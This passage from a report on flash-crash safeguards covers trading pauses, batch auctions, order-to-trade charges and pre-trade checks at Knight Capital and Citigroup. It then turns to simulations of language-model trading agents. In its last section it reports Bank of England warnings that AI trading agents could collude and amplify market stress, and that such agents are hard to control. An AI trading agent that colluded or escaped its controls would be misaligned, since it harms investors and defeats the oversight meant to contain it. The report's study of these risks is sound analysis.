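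A steady fall can also stay within the band, because the average price falls too. Suppose a fund that tracks the S&P 500 drops from $100 to $95 over three and a half minutes, about as fast as the E-mini did in the steepest part of the 2010 crash. If its price was steady before that, its five-minute average is $98.25. The fund is only 3.3% below the average, so trading continues. At a constant speed, the price has to fall by about 2% a minute to reach a 5% band. That speed would also have triggered the 2010 rule, so the new rule is stricter mainly for sudden moves.

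Separate pauses cover the whole American market and start when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close. In May 2010, the thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow Jones index, and the crash did not trigger them.

### Fewer extreme moves, but disputed effects afterwards

Pauses happen when prices are already swinging, so paused shares tend to be more volatile than others afterwards, even if the pause reduces their volatility. To measure a pause's effect, researchers need a good estimate of what would have happened without it.

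The SEC introduced single-share pauses in stages, so Brogaard and Roshak compared shares that had the new rule with shares that did not yet have it. As Guillaumie and colleagues report, extreme price moves became rarer and less severe under the rule. Brogaard and Roshak think well-informed traders held back some of their orders as prices neared the trigger, because a pause would stop them from using what they knew. The drawback is that prices also moved too little in response to real information.

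Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, compared 1,513 pauses in Nasdaq shares between June 2010 and June 2014 with similar price moves in the same shares before the pause rules existed. Traders posted more orders against the price trend when a pause was possible, and still more during the pause. Orders during the pause also gave useful information about where the price would settle.

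But volatility was higher before the pause and for up to 30 minutes after it, and spreads were wider. In the published version, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) conclude that pauses do not "cool off" markets. Their comparison relies on the market being otherwise much the same in the two periods. They found similar volatility and liquidity in both, but less visible changes, such as a different mix of traders, could still affect the result.

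ESMA's study is larger but has no such comparison group. It covers 8,896 halts on 20 European trading venues between April and December 2016, and its main analysis uses 4,250 of them. Guillaumie and colleagues compared conditions before and after each halt. They separately analysed the shares that halted repeatedly on 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the European Union. The table shows average changes in basis points.

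| Measure | Main sample, 2 minutes | Main sample, 10 minutes | Repeated halts on 24 June, 2 minutes | Repeated halts on 24 June, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility | +0.4 (not significant) | −1.7 | −9.6 | −24.3 |
| Spread | +3.4 | +0.8 | −33.1 | −59.7 |

In the main sample, trading became less volatile over ten minutes but slightly more expensive. On 24 June, both volatility and spreads fell sharply. These falls don't show that halts work better in a crisis, because markets usually become calmer after the worst moments of a crisis even without a halt.

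Brugler and Linton's study of London shares made a better comparison, between halts and "near-halts" in which the price came within one percentage point of the trigger. According to Guillaumie and colleagues, the study found that trading conditions in a share were worse after a halt caused by a price fall. It also concluded that halts helped stop poor conditions from spreading to other shares.

The newest evidence comes from Tokyo and is more favourable. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, examined about 500 of the largest companies each year from 2014 to 2021. Most pauses came at the morning opening. These 77,528 cases made up almost 9% of all share-days in the sample.

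The Tokyo exchange sets its triggers in yen, so similar shares can pause after different percentage moves. Suppose the limit is 30 yen for every share that closed between 1,000 and 1,500 yen. A share that closed at 1,000 yen pauses after a 3% move, but one that closed at 1,490 yen pauses after a move of about 2%. If both move 2.5% on the same news, only the second pauses. The researchers used such differences to separate the effect of pauses from that of news.

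By this method, a pause reduced volatility over the next half-hour by about 31% and narrowed the average spread by 7.6 basis points. A simple comparison of paused shares with other shares misleadingly suggested that pauses increased volatility. Order records show that the pauses helped because traders sent new limit orders against the price move, often at prices aggressive enough to reverse part of it. On average, about 14% of the initial move had disappeared by the time trading resumed.

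Toyota's shares, for example, closed at 6,309 yen on 12 March 2020. At 9:00 a.m. the next day, the waiting orders implied a price of 5,850 yen. The exchange delayed trading and widened the permitted price range every three minutes while orders continued to arrive. Trading began at 9:09 a.m. at 5,926 yen.

The Tokyo and Nasdaq results may both be right. Tokyo's pauses usually followed moves of 1.5% to 3% in large companies and mostly came before continuous trading started, whereas Nasdaq's followed much larger moves, mainly in small, thinly traded shares. Both studies found that traders used the pause to work out a better price. But Tokyo's pauses were less effective for volatile shares, after price falls and when the whole market had moved sharply, the conditions in which a flash crash is most likely. The 31% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a pause would do in a crash.

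Evidence from a real market-wide emergency is more mixed. American exchanges stopped all share trading for 15 minutes four times in March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that volatility and spreads were higher just after trading resumed, but that trading volume also rose and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most.

### What happens when other venues keep trading

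Donohue defended CME's pause by contrasting it with what happened in shares. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some companies on 6 May 2010, but brokers could send their orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble's price kept falling for 83 seconds after the exchange slowed trading in it. This explanation does not fit 3M, which by Donohue's own times reached its lowest price almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in its shares.

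A rule that halts every venue can also shift trading between them. Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, modelled a rule that stops both a main market and a smaller one, and found that traders move to the smaller market, where prices become more volatile. In the European data from 2016, when only a share's main exchange halted, traders on smaller venues mostly stopped too. They cancelled more than twice as many orders as they placed, volatility fell by about 70%, and the typical spread rose from 40 to 110 basis points. Guillaumie and colleagues call this a "hidden" halt. When a smaller venue halted instead, spreads on the main exchange hardly changed.

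A pause on the leading venue affects every venue that relies on its prices. If trading on those venues slows too, the pause can work almost as if it covered them all. But anyone who has to sell on a smaller venue during the pause will find few buyers, and one large order could move the price a long way.

During the sterling crash of 7 October 2016, CME paused trading in sterling futures, but banks and currency platforms continued to trade pounds. Programs there used the futures price to help set their quotes. Without it, they had less information about the pound's value and more reason to withdraw, and few dealers were at work at that hour to replace them. The pause protected futures traders but may have made trading harder in the much larger currency market. Its effect is hard to measure because dealers were also withdrawing for other reasons.

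American shares fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015, and price bands set off more than a thousand five-minute pauses in individual shares and exchange-traded funds. Each pause followed the rules, but together they caused the funds' prices to diverge from the value of the shares they held.

That link depends on arbitrageurs, who buy a fund when it is cheaper than the shares it holds and sell those shares. Suppose a fund worth $100 holds equal amounts of ten shares, and all ten fall 8%. If four are not trading and still show their old prices, the fund appears to be worth $95.20 when it is worth $92. Arbitrageurs cannot tell how far the four shares will fall once they trade again, and they cannot sell them in the meantime. If they stop buying the fund, a few impatient sellers could push its price down to $80. The fund then hits its own price band and pauses, which makes arbitrage even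 harder.

Donohue had warned of much the same problem in June 2010. He said that pauses in individual shares would make index values unreliable and hedging harder, so firms might provide less liquidity. His company sold index futures, so it had an interest in the rules, but his warning was accurate in this case.

When each exchange reopens after a pause also matters, because one that reopens early has only part of the market's orders, and its first prices may be poor guides for the rest of the market. Under the 2010 rule, a share's main exchange was supposed to reopen it first, but other exchanges could resume trading if that took more than ten minutes. In March 2020, exchanges still reopened at noticeably different times after the market-wide halts.

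### China's race to the limit

China's market-wide pause rule lasted only four trading days. From January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the rest of the day. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It did so again on 7 January, when the market closed 30 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose by 2% the next day.

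The rule may have caused some of the selling it was meant to prevent. Investors who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and their sales push prices closer to the level that triggers the closure. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Subrahmanyam's 1994 model was an early account of it.

In this simplified example, an investor who sells at once loses 1% to a poor price. An investor who waits may be unable to sell if the market closes, and fears a further loss before it reopens. Selling early is worthwhile if the chance of a closure multiplied by the feared loss exceeds 1%. That chance starts at 22%, and each investor's sales raise it.

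| Investor | Feared loss if unable to sell | Sells if the chance of closure exceeds | Chance of closure after selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| B | 4% | 25% | 42% |
| C | 2.5% | 40% | 55% |
| D | 2% | 50% | 70% |

At first, only investor A has a reason to sell early. By the end, all four have sold and the closure has become likely, although there has been no news. The rule itself creates this feedback loop, which does not require fast programs.

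The incentive to sell early depends heavily on how long trading stops. If the pause lasted only five minutes and nobody feared losing more than 0.8% in that time, none of the four would sell early, however likely the pause became. This may be why the magnet effect was a greater danger in China, where the second limit closed the market until the next day. The limits were also close together, so after the first pause, another fall of two percentage points was enough to end trading.

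*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) develops a fuller mathematical model in which investors trade to share risk. They cannot adjust their holdings while the market is closed, so shares are less attractive to hold when a closure is near. In the model, as the price approaches the level that triggers a closure, volatility rises steeply, trading surges, and large falls become more likely than large rises. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also report that simply having the rule makes the price more likely to reach the trigger.

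The evidence for a magnet effect in real markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that data support their model, which also fits Hautsch and Horvath's finding that volatility was higher before Nasdaq pauses. Guillaumie and colleagues review studies in which prices in Taiwan sped up mainly towards upper limits and trading in India sped up only towards lower ones. Brogaard and Roshak found no magnet effect in American shares, nor did Kasahara and Yamada at Tokyo's opening auctions.

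China's experience cannot show whether the rule caused the falls, because the market was already under stress when the rule began. Guillaumie and colleagues describe a rush to sell before the limit as only a potential explanation, and the market might have fallen by 7% on one or both days without the rule. The timing is still suggestive, since the market reached the limit twice in four days and recovered slightly after the regulator removed the rule.

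Several designs could weaken the effect. Subrahmanyam's work suggests making halts partly random, so that traders cannot tell exactly when to sell. About half of the European venues in ESMA's study kept their triggers secret, but traders who do not know when or for how long a market might stop may be less willing to post orders in it. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes basing the trigger on volatility instead of a price level, which reduces the effect in its model.

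### Conditions for a useful pause

The successes and failures suggest that a pause is most likely to help if it covers the leading venue and the others either stop or follow its prices, if traders can enter orders before a single auction restarts trading, and if they have little to gain from selling before the pause begins. The E-mini's pause met these conditions. It covered the only exchange that traded the contract, lasted five seconds and ended with an auction. It also began within milliseconds of the sales that set it off, so traders had no time to sell ahead of it.

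These conditions can conflict. A halt that covers every venue keeps prices from collapsing on a thin market while it lasts, but it gives investors more reason to sell before it starts, because they will have nowhere else to sell. China's halt, for example, was fully coordinated across its two main stock exchanges. A short pause reduces this conflict but may not give people enough time to assess real news. Tokyo's design offers a compromise because the pause ends as soon as enough opposing orders arrive.

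The American rules do not adapt in this way. In a March 2026 comparison of pause rules, Kasahara and Yamada still describe bands of typically 5% and a fixed five-minute pause. That is 60 times as long as the pause in the E-mini. No study has compared the two lengths in the same market under similar conditions.

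## Slower matching, message charges and checks on orders

A trading pause starts only after prices have moved, but other safeguards apply all the time, including slower matching of orders, charges for sending too many messages, and automatic checks inside trading firms. Most of the evidence on slower matching concerns everyday trading costs. It is weak evidence about crashes, because a rule that lowers costs on an ordinary day may do nothing when prices collapse.

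### Delays of less than a millisecond

The American stock exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds before they reach its order book. A delay changes who wins a race only if some messages are exempt from it. IEX updates the prices of certain waiting orders without the delay, so those prices can change before a fast trader's order arrives. Some other exchanges delay only orders that would trade at once and let cancellations through immediately. The median winning margin in the London races of 2015 was 46 microseconds, so a head start of 350 microseconds would usually be enough for a quoting firm to cancel in time.

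Such delays probably do little to slow a crash. One round of action and reaction takes about 0.18 milliseconds, according to the London figures. Adding a delay of 0.35 milliseconds lengthens it to about 0.53 milliseconds, so ten rounds still take only about five milliseconds. Exempting cancellations from the delay could deepen a fall, because buyers could withdraw their orders while a large sell order was still delayed.

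### How batch auctions remove the gain from being first

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them at a single price.

Suppose trader A is offering 1,000 shares at $50.02 when news raises their value to $50.10. A tries to cancel and trader B tries to buy. B's message reaches the exchange ten microseconds before A's.

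In continuous trading, B buys the shares and gains $80 at A's expense. In a batch auction, the exchange waits until the end of the interval to match orders. By then A's cancellation has also arrived, so B gets nothing unless the interval ends within B's ten-microsecond lead. With intervals of a tenth of a second, the chance of that is one in 10,000.

If A misses the news altogether, B still has to compete with other buyers on price. Another trader could send a bid of $50.09 several milliseconds after B and win the shares. This competition pushes the auction price towards $50.10, so most of the $80 goes to A.

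Continuous trading becomes riskier for a trader who posts quotes as more traders compete to react first. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, explain that if N traders are equally fast, one tries to cancel its outdated quote while the other N − 1 try to trade against it. The quoting trader loses with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 50% with two traders and 90% with ten. Quoting firms recover these losses by charging everyone a wider spread.

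Auctions help less when the intervals between them are very short. In the model from *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020), more frequent auctions make it more likely that only one fast trader arrives in time for a given auction. That trader faces no competition and can keep the profit.

### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

The Taiwan Stock Exchange provided a rare test of faster matching on 23 March 2020, when it replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. The change came during the pandemic sell-off, which makes its effects harder to isolate. BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time* reports that the main share index fell 3.7% that day.

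Indriawan and his co-authors compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, which left out the worst of the turmoil. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by the trading firm Citadel Securities, compared the full years before and after the switch, with Hong Kong as the control, and reached nearly the opposite conclusions.

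| Change after the switch | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | +5.8% | +15% |
| Volatility | +5.4% | −18% |
| Trading cost | +5.1% | Lower |
| Depth | −3.4% at the best price | More than doubled over five price levels |

Some of the disagreement comes from the methods. Citadel Securities obtained its 18% by adding a 5.5% fall in Taiwan to a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong. Dividing 0.945 by 1.125 instead gives a relative fall of about 16%. The same correction reduces the extra growth in volume from 15% to about 9%, which is closer to the other estimate. The firm's main measure of the spread is also a measure of short-term volatility, so the lower cost and the lower volatility are not separate findings. The firm makes money by quoting prices in continuous markets, which is a reason to check its figures carefully but does not make them wrong.

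The depth results can both be right, since they cover different parts of the order book. Orders further from the best price matter more in a crash, and only Citadel Securities has evidence on these. However, its figures for the auction period count the orders left over after each auction, while its figures for continuous trading count the orders in a live book.

Indriawan and colleagues have the stronger design. Their clearest result, which supports the theory, is that the cost to quoting traders of being caught with outdated prices rose by 36.4%. The effect on investors' total cost is less certain. That increase was about 1.7 basis points, while the other part of the total, which covers quoting firms' expenses and profits, fell by about 1.9 basis points. Together these estimates imply almost no change, although in a separate regression on the total they estimated a rise of 5.1%. In the least-traded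 third of companies, the total cost did not change.

Earlier changes in Taiwan suggest that slower matching is not always better. The exchange shortened its auction interval in four steps from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that overall market quality improved. An interval of a few seconds or less may therefore be a reasonable compromise for everyday trading, but none of these studies measured how often flash crashes happened.

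### Whether batch auctions soften crashes

In comments to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argue that batching should make markets deeper and therefore less prone to mini flash crashes. They also expect firms to write more reliable programs if they no longer have to sacrifice safety checks for speed. Both arguments are plausible, but the comments include no test of either.

Batching limits how many times programs can react to one another. At the London speeds, more than 500 rounds of reaction fit into a tenth of a second, and holding a single auction in that time reduces them to one. With one auction a second, ten successive price falls would take at least nine seconds, so no event could meet Nanex's definition. The price could still drop just as far from one auction to the next.

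*On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on crashes. It uses order records for one large Indian company from April to June 2006. The company's share price fell more than 3% and recovered within 15 minutes on both 19 May and 22 May. Jagannathan ran the original orders through simulated auctions and compared the resulting prices with the real ones.

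Auctions held every second barely changed the path of the crash on 22 May, though they narrowed the average price range within each minute of the crash from 2.24% to 1.75%. The exchange eventually halted trading that day. Auctions held every minute had a much larger effect. The table shows how far the day's highest price was above its lowest.

| Method of trading | 19 May | 22 May | Average of other days |
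|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 17% | 30% | 5% |
| Auction every minute | 13% | 14% | 4% |

In the one-minute simulation, the order book was deeper before the 22 May crash because buyers and sellers had more time to gather before each auction. Trading volume fell by almost a fifth, which gives exchanges a financial reason to prefer continuous trading.

The simulation's main weakness is that it keeps every order and cancellation the same, although traders would have seen different prices and reacted to them. Jagannathan found that short-term professional traders normally finished the day holding only 4% of the volume they had traded. Under one-minute auctions, the same orders would have left them with 14%, so they would have had to change their strategies. They might have posted fewer orders, or quoted worse prices to cover the extra risk. Two crashes in one company's shares also cannot show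 whether auctions would make crashes less frequent.

### Charges for too many messages

Some exchanges charge firms that send many orders for each trade they complete. If a program sends 50,000 orders and makes 100 trades, its order-to-trade ratio is 500. One purpose of the charge is to limit the load on exchange computers. A surge of cancellations slowed those computers during the Treasury event of 2014.

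The National Stock Exchange of India's *Levy of charges for High Order to Trade Ratio* (2012) announced charges for member firms that send many orders per trade. The charges applied to derivatives from 2 July 2012 and were based on each firm's algorithmic orders over a whole day. Orders sent during a brief crash hardly change a daily ratio. If a firm sends a million orders and makes 10,000 trades in a day, its ratio is 100. Another 5,000 orders during a one-second collapse would raise it only to 100.5.

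SEBI's *Revision of Order-to-Trade Ratio (OTR) framework* (2026) changed the rules from 6 April 2026. Orders for share and index options no longer count towards the penalty if they are within 40% or 20 rupees of the last traded price, whichever range is wider, according to Talukdar's *New Sebi rule for stock market* (2026). The previous limit was 0.75%, according to New Kerala's *NSE Eases OTR Rules for Options Trading, New Norms Effective April 6*. For an option that last traded at 100 rupees, the exempt range grew from 99.25–100.75 rupees to 60–140 rupees. The exchange also exempted algorithmic orders from designated market makers and left the rules for futures and ordinary shares unchanged.

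The exemptions protect everyday liquidity, because a firm that keeps quotes near the current price has to update them often. But a crash deepens when those same quotes suddenly disappear. If the charge had no exemptions, firms might leave their orders in place for longer, which made crashes rarer but longer in the simulation by Jacob Leal and colleagues. Firms might also post fewer orders, which would leave the order book thinner.

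### Checks before an order reaches the market

A pre-trade check automatically tests an order's size, price or rate before the order reaches an exchange. A hard block stops the order, while a soft block displays a warning that a trader can override. A kill switch cancels a program's or firm's waiting orders and prevents it from sending new ones.

In November 2010, the SEC adopted the market access rule, which requires such checks at brokers with direct access to American exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the main requirements. Brokers must block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that appear mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. Each broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year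 that they comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, was already subject to the rule when its order-routing program failed. The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped this function when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

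In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders with this signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, it kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already traded.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with unwanted purchases worth about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and unwanted sales worth about $3.15 billion in 74 others, and lost more than $460 million.

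Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the loss:

- Its systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace of the incident, the program would have passed it in less than a second.
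- The main risk monitor relied on people to notice a problem, did not display the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy.
- Staff had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to fix it while it was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function on those too.

A control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it could have detected the fault almost at once. A kill switch would have helped only if a person or another program had triggered it at the right time.

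In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades. The SEC concluded that Knight's trading contributed to such moves, but did not estimate how much of the movement came from other programs' reactions. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

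Citigroup's London business had many more working checks, but a typing mistake still got through. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

A box on the screen should have revealed the error. But a data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed a value of −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. A warning window then appeared that contained 711 messages but showed only the first 18. The trader could override every soft block without scrolling down, and did so.

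| Stage | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Remaining after hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Remaining after the trading system rejected seven orders | $189 billion |
| Still available to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The checks removed about 94% of the mistaken basket. Most of the rest never reached the market because the trading program was selling it in small pieces over the day. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 9:07 a.m., 11 minutes after entering the order, and cancelled the order by 9:10, after several attempts.

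A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have prevented every sale. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but its London desk had not. Another check suspended trading in a share if its price moved past a set limit. Citigroup had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because of the pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

The staff meant to catch problems also missed this one. The usual monitoring team was away, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. While Citigroup's own program was selling, that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and the team e-mailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

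Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators say only that the fall coincided with Citigroup's orders. It was a public holiday in Britain, and other traders could have made the fall larger by selling or withdrawing, but the notices contain no account-level records to show whether they did.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million in its *Final Notice* (2024). The Prudential Regulation Authority criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them, and for leaving weaknesses in place after repeated warnings since 2018. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had blocked baskets worth more than $4 billion, cut the limit for a single share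 from $2 billion to $250 million, and restored the 5% price limit.

### When every program passes its checks

Both incidents began with a mistake at one firm, whose orders then interacted with other firms' programs. Pre-trade checks suit this kind of problem because the faulty orders are far larger or more numerous than the firm intended. The checks are much less useful when many programs, all working as designed, cause prices to fall.

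In May 2010, for example, the 16 fastest E-mini accounts sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the trading pause, an average of 125 each. If every firm had blocked orders for more than 250 contracts, each account could still have sold 125 in a single order. None of the firms could see the others' orders in advance, and there was no faulty program for a kill switch to stop.

A check based on the market price can respond to a fall that many firms cause together. Citigroup's limit suspends an order after the price moves 5%, whoever caused the move. However, a 5% fall suspends buy orders as well as sell orders. If many firms used the same limit, their programs would stop selling at the same moment, but they would also stop buying.

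## AI trading agents in experiments and in use

AI trading agents may act alike because many of them use the same few language models to make decisions. As Kohli (2026) points out in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, trading data on such agents do not yet exist at scale, so most of the evidence comes from experiments and simulations.

### How much AI agents trade today

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) says that by September 2026 the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which AI agents trade. In July, Robinhood announced that all its American customers could let an agent trade options. The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control or how often they trade.

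Many more people use AI for advice than to place trades. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions and 24% named herding as a concern. The 62% includes people who ask a chatbot a question and then place the order themselves.

Agents built on language models are slow by market standards. TradingAgents, a popular open-source program in which several AI analysts debate each trade, took more than 240 seconds per decision in its fastest configuration. The fastest programs in London in 2015 could react in about 30 microseconds. An agent as slow as TradingAgents cannot respond during an event that lasts less than a second, although its order could start one. Many slow agents could still cause a flash crash if they all sold within the same few minutes.

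Published AI trading agents have similar designs. Of the 15 academic agents Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 used models from the GPT-4 family and 14 read news. Seven of the 15 have released their code. None of the seven can send an order to a broker without further work, and none enforces a loss limit outside the language model. Users who connect one to a real account would have to add such a limit themselves.

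### The Bank of England's position

In October 2025, the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets. Jonathan Hall, an external member of its Financial Policy Committee, told British MPs that it would keep watching for problems such as herding, as Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

The Bank's warnings became more specific in 2026. In June, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic (Seers, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). She also warned that agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank is studying with the BIS and Germany's central bank whether AI agents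 herd, and whether circuit breakers or kill switches would help, according to a Hong Kong news report (信報財經新聞, *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*).

Hall said in November that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published two weeks later, adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of interacting agents. It also warns that shared technologies and providers are tying the financial system more closely together.

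Hall's two statements are compatible, because the first describes current risk and the second describes what agents could do. The simulations below test parts of the second statement.

### Three language models and a falling price

Wang and Saxena first measured how language models trade, then put simulated agents that behave the same way into a market. They tested gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each, and had to buy, sell or hold. Each description gave the model a holding of 300 shares and showed how the price had moved over the last five minutes and whether the holding was making a loss. Half the descriptions also contained a bad news headline.

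Without a headline, the three models behaved very differently:

- Luna never traded, however far the price had moved.
- DeepSeek sold after large falls if its holding was already losing money. After a 6% fall, it sold in eight of nine answers.
- Gemini often bought after a fall if it had only just acquired its shares, in up to six of nine answers. If the holding was losing money, it sold in up to three of nine.

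In the simulated market, one stock with a constant value of $100 trades for an hour in one-second steps. Each agent holds 300 shares, makes a decision every 240 seconds and, if it sells, sells all its shares. The agents draw their decisions from the language model's measured answers instead of calling the model each time. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

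An ordinary investor then sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The price has to drop by about $2.50 before the value traders buy 200 shares a second, so this sale alone causes a fall of 2.6%. Wang and Saxena count any fall of at least 5% within the hour as a flash crash.

### When a small fall became a flash crash

The researchers ran each setting 50 times. The 2.6% fall became a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% of runs with 300. With 800 agents, the price fell by at least 10% in 98% of runs. None of these runs involved an attack on the market or tampering with an agent.

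These numbers are consistent with how much the value traders can buy. A 5% fall requires total selling of about 400 shares a second, so the agents must add 200 a second to the original sale. Over one 240-second decision cycle, that is 48,000 shares, or the entire holdings of 160 agents. More than 160 are needed in practice because not every agent sells in the same cycle.

A crash required more Gemini agents because some of them bought the cheaper shares. The fall became a flash crash in 58% of runs with 600 Gemini agents and 92% with 800. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a few answers in which the model chose to sell. Resampling the nine answers for each situation gave crash rates from 0% to 100% for 800 Gemini agents and from 40% to 100% for 300 DeepSeek agents.

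Luna's agents added nothing to the fall because they ignored price changes. They did not reduce it either, since they never bought. This behaviour was partly a result of their instructions. In another test, the researchers told the models to act as different types of investor, including a momentum trader. When 400 Luna agents were divided among five such types, the same sale caused a flash crash in every run.

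All three models also sold on bad news, Luna in 77% of cases and the other two in every case. When the real value of the share dropped by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the share's new value. Selling was a reasonable response for each agent, but together they sold faster than the value traders could buy.

The table shows how the average deepest fall changed when the researchers altered the market or the DeepSeek agents.

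| Setting | Fall without agents | Fall with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2.6% | 6.6% |
| Value traders buy twice as much | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Value traders buy half as much | 5.1% | 18.0% |
| Agents decide every 60 seconds | 2.6% | 24.2% |
| Each agent has its own cycle of 60 to 600 seconds | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 2.6% | 4.9% |

Faster agents did much more harm because they sold again before the value traders had absorbed the previous sales. The amount of buying from value traders mattered just as much. When it doubled, 400 DeepSeek agents added less than one percentage point to the fall.

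This is also the simulation's main weakness. Its value traders know the share's true worth, never run out of money and never leave. Real buyers can be unsure of a share's worth, run out of money or leave, as they did in May 2010. On the other hand, the simulation has no fast traders who compete to buy an underpriced share. If it included such traders and they bought in large amounts, a crash would require many more agents.

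The simulated share is thinly traded, since a sale of about $12 million lowered its price by 2.6%. In tests with a bad headline and a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash every time. That is only about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but all 1,500 would have to hold the same share and use models that respond in the same way.

The researchers also checked the method by letting Luna make more than 10,000 live decisions in the simulated market, and the crash rates matched. That check used a headline with bad news, so it does not confirm the results for falls without news.

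### Limits that stop an agent from trading

Wang and Saxena then added two safeguards that work without the language model. A hard limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full holding, and caps its holding at 300 shares. An automatic freeze blocks all the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 agents. In the last two columns, a larger sale causes a 9.2% fall on its own, about the size of the 2010 crash.

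| Safeguard | Small sale, DeepSeek | Small sale, Gemini | Large sale, DeepSeek | Large sale, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguard | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Hard limit | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The hard limit removed about five-sixths of the decline that the DeepSeek agents had added to the small fall, and all of what they had added to the large one. Some of the added decline remained in the small fall because some agents sold before their losses reached 3%. The freeze did slightly better but sometimes stopped trading unnecessarily. It halted trading among 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times per calm hour, partly because the agents' own purchases moved the price.

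The outcome depends heavily on what an agent does when it reaches its limit. When a stop-loss order that sold the shares at the same 3% loss replaced the hard limit, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs across all types of shock. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past the threshold, much as stop orders did in the E-mini and forced sales did in cryptocurrency.

The American price bands made no difference after the small sale, because the price fell too gradually to reach them. In the larger fall, the pauses reduced but did not remove the DeepSeek agents' effect, and the price still dropped by 12.9%.

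### Shared models in automated wealth management

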